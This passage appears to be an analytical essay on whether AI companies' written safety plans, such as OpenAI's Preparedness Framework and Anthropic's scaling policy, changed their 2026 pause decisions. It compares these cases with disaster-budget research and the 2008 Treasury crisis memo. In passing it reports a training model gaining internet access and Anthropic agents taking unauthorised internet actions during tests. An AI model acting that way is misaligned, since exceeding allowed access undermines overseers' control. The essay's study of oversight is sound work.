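Some of these rules were soon tested. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet, and according to IT之家 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The August rule on pausing may have sped up that decision, though the rule covered a single suspicious activity and the company stopped far more. OpenAI has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Many of those standards were only weeks or months old, so they had had little time to go out of date.

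### Anthropic paused after dropping its pledge

Anthropic's case looks like the reverse of OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. By September it had nonetheless temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet during tests, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) adds that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

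Anthropic paused without a pledge in force, while OpenAI, which had a rule about halting, halted only in part. At both companies, an incident seems to have contributed more to the pause than a written promise did. But two companies are a small sample, and they were watching each other. Anthropic's staff had also worked for more than two years under a policy that specified when to stop. Even after the company withdrew that promise, the policy may have made pausing easier because staff had already thought about it.

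Anthropic's decisions in late November are harder to interpret. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed the pretraining of new models, the first stage of training, by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incident.

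If that is right, the delay is more likely to have been a planned decision than the summer's pauses were. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's voluntary actions alongside principles he wants lawmakers to adopt, and called the actions first steps towards following those principles. Since he published both at once, readers can't tell whether Anthropic slowed down because of the principles or wrote them partly to explain why it had slowed down.

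Anthropic also committed in September to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei wrote that by November the company had begun working with them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same commitment, has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. On his account, the promise changed what the companies did, but less than they had said it would.

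Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a more successful plan. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October 2026. But this was ordinary research with a deadline, and Anthropic already had a method in mind when it set the goal. Staff might have finished just as soon if the company hadn't published the goal.

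### Rules that a company can rewrite

A plan can also fail because the organization that made it changes it before it applies. OpenAI had said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but it replaced that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI cleared Astra for release under the new rules. The old rule might have stopped the release, depending on whether OpenAI measured the risk before or after adding safeguards.

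Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but the company judges for itself whether it has met most of them. Its leaders can also reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework.

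Any estimate of whether people will use a plan should include the chance that it will be rewritten first. If a company has a one-in-five chance each year of weakening a costly rule, the rule has about an even chance of lasting three years. A rule with a 20% chance of changing a decision today would then have about a 10% chance in three years, before allowing for anything else that might go wrong.

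Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has kept to a rule it did not rewrite. When the framework came out, ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it gave the public little view of OpenAI's security. Few people can test Astra's safeguards, which OpenAI publicly called sufficient. The companies' own documents are therefore good evidence of what a company announced and when, but weaker evidence of why it acted.

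A plan made in advance depends heavily on its trigger, and companies could dispute the one in OpenAI's newest proposal. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggest shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a limit, the company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores. A company that wanted to continue could use any of these problems to argue that it had not reached the limit, and staff could lose days of crunch time to that argument.

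### Scenarios that powerful people read

Few planners reach the people who make the largest decisions. The AI Futures Project reached Vice President JD Vance, who read its scenario *AI 2027*, according to Axios. Axios also reports that the scenario drew attention from AI researchers and the media, but it does not report that Vance decided anything differently as a result.

He may have benefited from the scenario even if no decision visibly came of it. The scenario was a fairly good guide to what AI systems would be able to do, so someone who had read it might have understood the events of 2026 sooner. But good evidence that it changed a decision would be a document that cites it, an official's account of what she would otherwise have done, or a policy so specific that it could hardly have come from anywhere else.

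The group published *AI 2040*, its proposal to delay superintelligence, in July 2026. The group knew that Congress was gridlocked and that the Trump administration had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for laws to slow the most advanced AI development, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both resemble parts of the proposal, but this is weak evidence that the proposal influenced them. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and the summer's incidents had given everyone a new reason to slow down.

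Suppose the proposal raised the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 31% (both figures are invented). If a slowdown then happened, there would be only about a 3% chance that the proposal made the difference. Someone who read *AI 2040* in July and saw a slowdown a year later would probably give it much more credit. Knowing which famous people had read it would not help estimate how much it raised the chance of a slowdown.

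The clearest change in course since *AI 2040* came from AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement before either passes serious domestic regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be better to start with domestic regulation and build up to an agreement. The group spent most of a week drafting ways to do this. It could presumably work so quickly because it had already spent a year on the subject, even though it had to reverse the order of two of the scenario's main steps. Supporters of planning expect it to help in this way, but the evidence would be stronger if officials had used the new proposals.

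### What disaster budgets can and can't show

In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra combined data on natural disasters, government spending and elections in the United States. They estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. They also found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending.

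The $15 estimate comes from a statistical analysis of past spending, not an experiment. Places that received more money for preparation may have differed in other ways that also reduced damage, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they could measure. The estimate is also an average over many kinds of spending.

That average is weak evidence about the value of writing a playbook, because preparedness money can pay for flood defences, equipment and training. A flood wall, or the stored food behind WFP's largest savings, is useful even if nobody in the town has read the emergency plan. Written instructions on who may shut down an AI model work only if someone reads them and others obey.

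A programme's overall return also may not show the return on the written plan. An agency might spend $1 million on a warehouse and $5,000 of staff time on a plan for using it, and later save $3.4 million. The plan returned $20 for every dollar if the agency would have saved $3.3 million without it, and nothing if the agency would have saved the full $3.4 million anyway. A study of the whole programme would report about $3.40 per dollar in both cases. To measure the plan's effect, researchers would have to compare agencies that had the same warehouse but different plans.

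Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief but not preparation may be more useful here than their $15 estimate. It suggests that officials will tend to prepare too little, even where preparation would pay well. This fits Cotton-Barratt's suspicion that people avoid work that may look wasted afterwards, but it doesn't show that people use the plans that exist.

### The bank plan of 2008

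The US Treasury had a crisis plan ready before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, and officials drew on it. In April 2008, a month after the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel of the Treasury wrote a short memo known as "Break the Glass". Its main proposal was that the government buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks. It also discussed alternatives, including buying shares in the banks.

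The crisis came in September, when Lehman Brothers failed. Within days the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets, a plan close to the memo's main proposal. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill, and Congress passed a revised one on 3 October. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would use $250 billion to buy shares in banks instead.

The memo probably gave officials a quicker start, because they had already compared the main options. They soon dropped its preferred option for one of the alternatives, so they would have done worse with a plan that covered only the favourite. Even with the memo, officials still needed Congress to authorise the spending, which took two House votes during a panic.

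Kashkari went on to run the programme, so one of the people who had thought hardest about the plan was there to carry it out. However, the case doesn't include a count of the hours spent on the memo or the days it saved, so we can't use it to calculate how much time was saved per hour of planning. The Treasury also had capable economists who might have drafted something similar in a weekend.

### Why famous cases mislead

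People remember "Break the Glass" because the crisis came and officials used the plan. Few people hear of a plan that goes unused. Suppose organisations write 100 crisis plans and use 10 of them. If historians later describe eight of the used plans and three of the unused ones, a reader who knows only of those 11 will think organisations used 73% of their plans, when they used 10%.

Company announcements have a similar bias, because companies have more reason to publicize following their frameworks than ignoring them. The evidence also misses some of the benefits of planning, because a plan that prevents a crisis leaves no crisis decision to study. For example, a team might fix a security flaw that it found while writing a playbook and never need the playbook.

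The five decisions in the next table were also chosen because the companies publicised them. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Decision in 2026 | What the company had written beforehand | Did it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra and access to it | Critical cyber threshold, 2025 | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses some training after the Hugging Face attack | General warnings, but no trigger for this pause | Little sign of it |
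| OpenAI stops its most advanced training for 11 days | August rule on pausing suspicious activity | Possibly |
| Anthropic pauses some training after its own incidents | A policy without its earlier pledge to pause | Little sign of it |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and pauses general releases | Principles published at about the same time | Impossible to tell |

Counting only the first row as a success gives a rate of one in five, or 20%. The cases are not a random sample, but if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 72%. Counting the 11-day stop too would raise the rate to 40%, with an interval from about 5% to 85%. Both intervals include the 7.5% success rate that the 100-hour plan needed, so these cases can't show whether such a plan is worth writing.

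They also concern plans with formal authority. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, and a committee of its board oversees decisions made under it. A playbook that one researcher writes in her spare time has none of that authority, so people are probably less likely to follow it. However, she can make it far more specific, for example by listing whom to call, and an engineer handling an incident may find that more useful than a capability threshold.

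Companies could collect better evidence with little effort. They could list their crisis plans in advance, then record after every incident, including minor ones, whether anyone opened the relevant plan and what they did differently because of it. These records would cover unused plans as well as successful ones, but they still wouldn't show what staff would have done without a plan.

An experiment could come closer to showing whether plans change decisions. Researchers could run the same tabletop exercise with 20 teams and give a playbook to 10 of them, chosen at random. With ten players per team and two-hour sessions, this would take 400 hours of players' time. Suppose eight of the teams with a playbook shut down the dangerous system within the first hour, compared with three of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the researchers would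 want to repeat the exercise before relying on the result. The players would also know that the emergency was invented and that shutting down the system would have no consequences for them.
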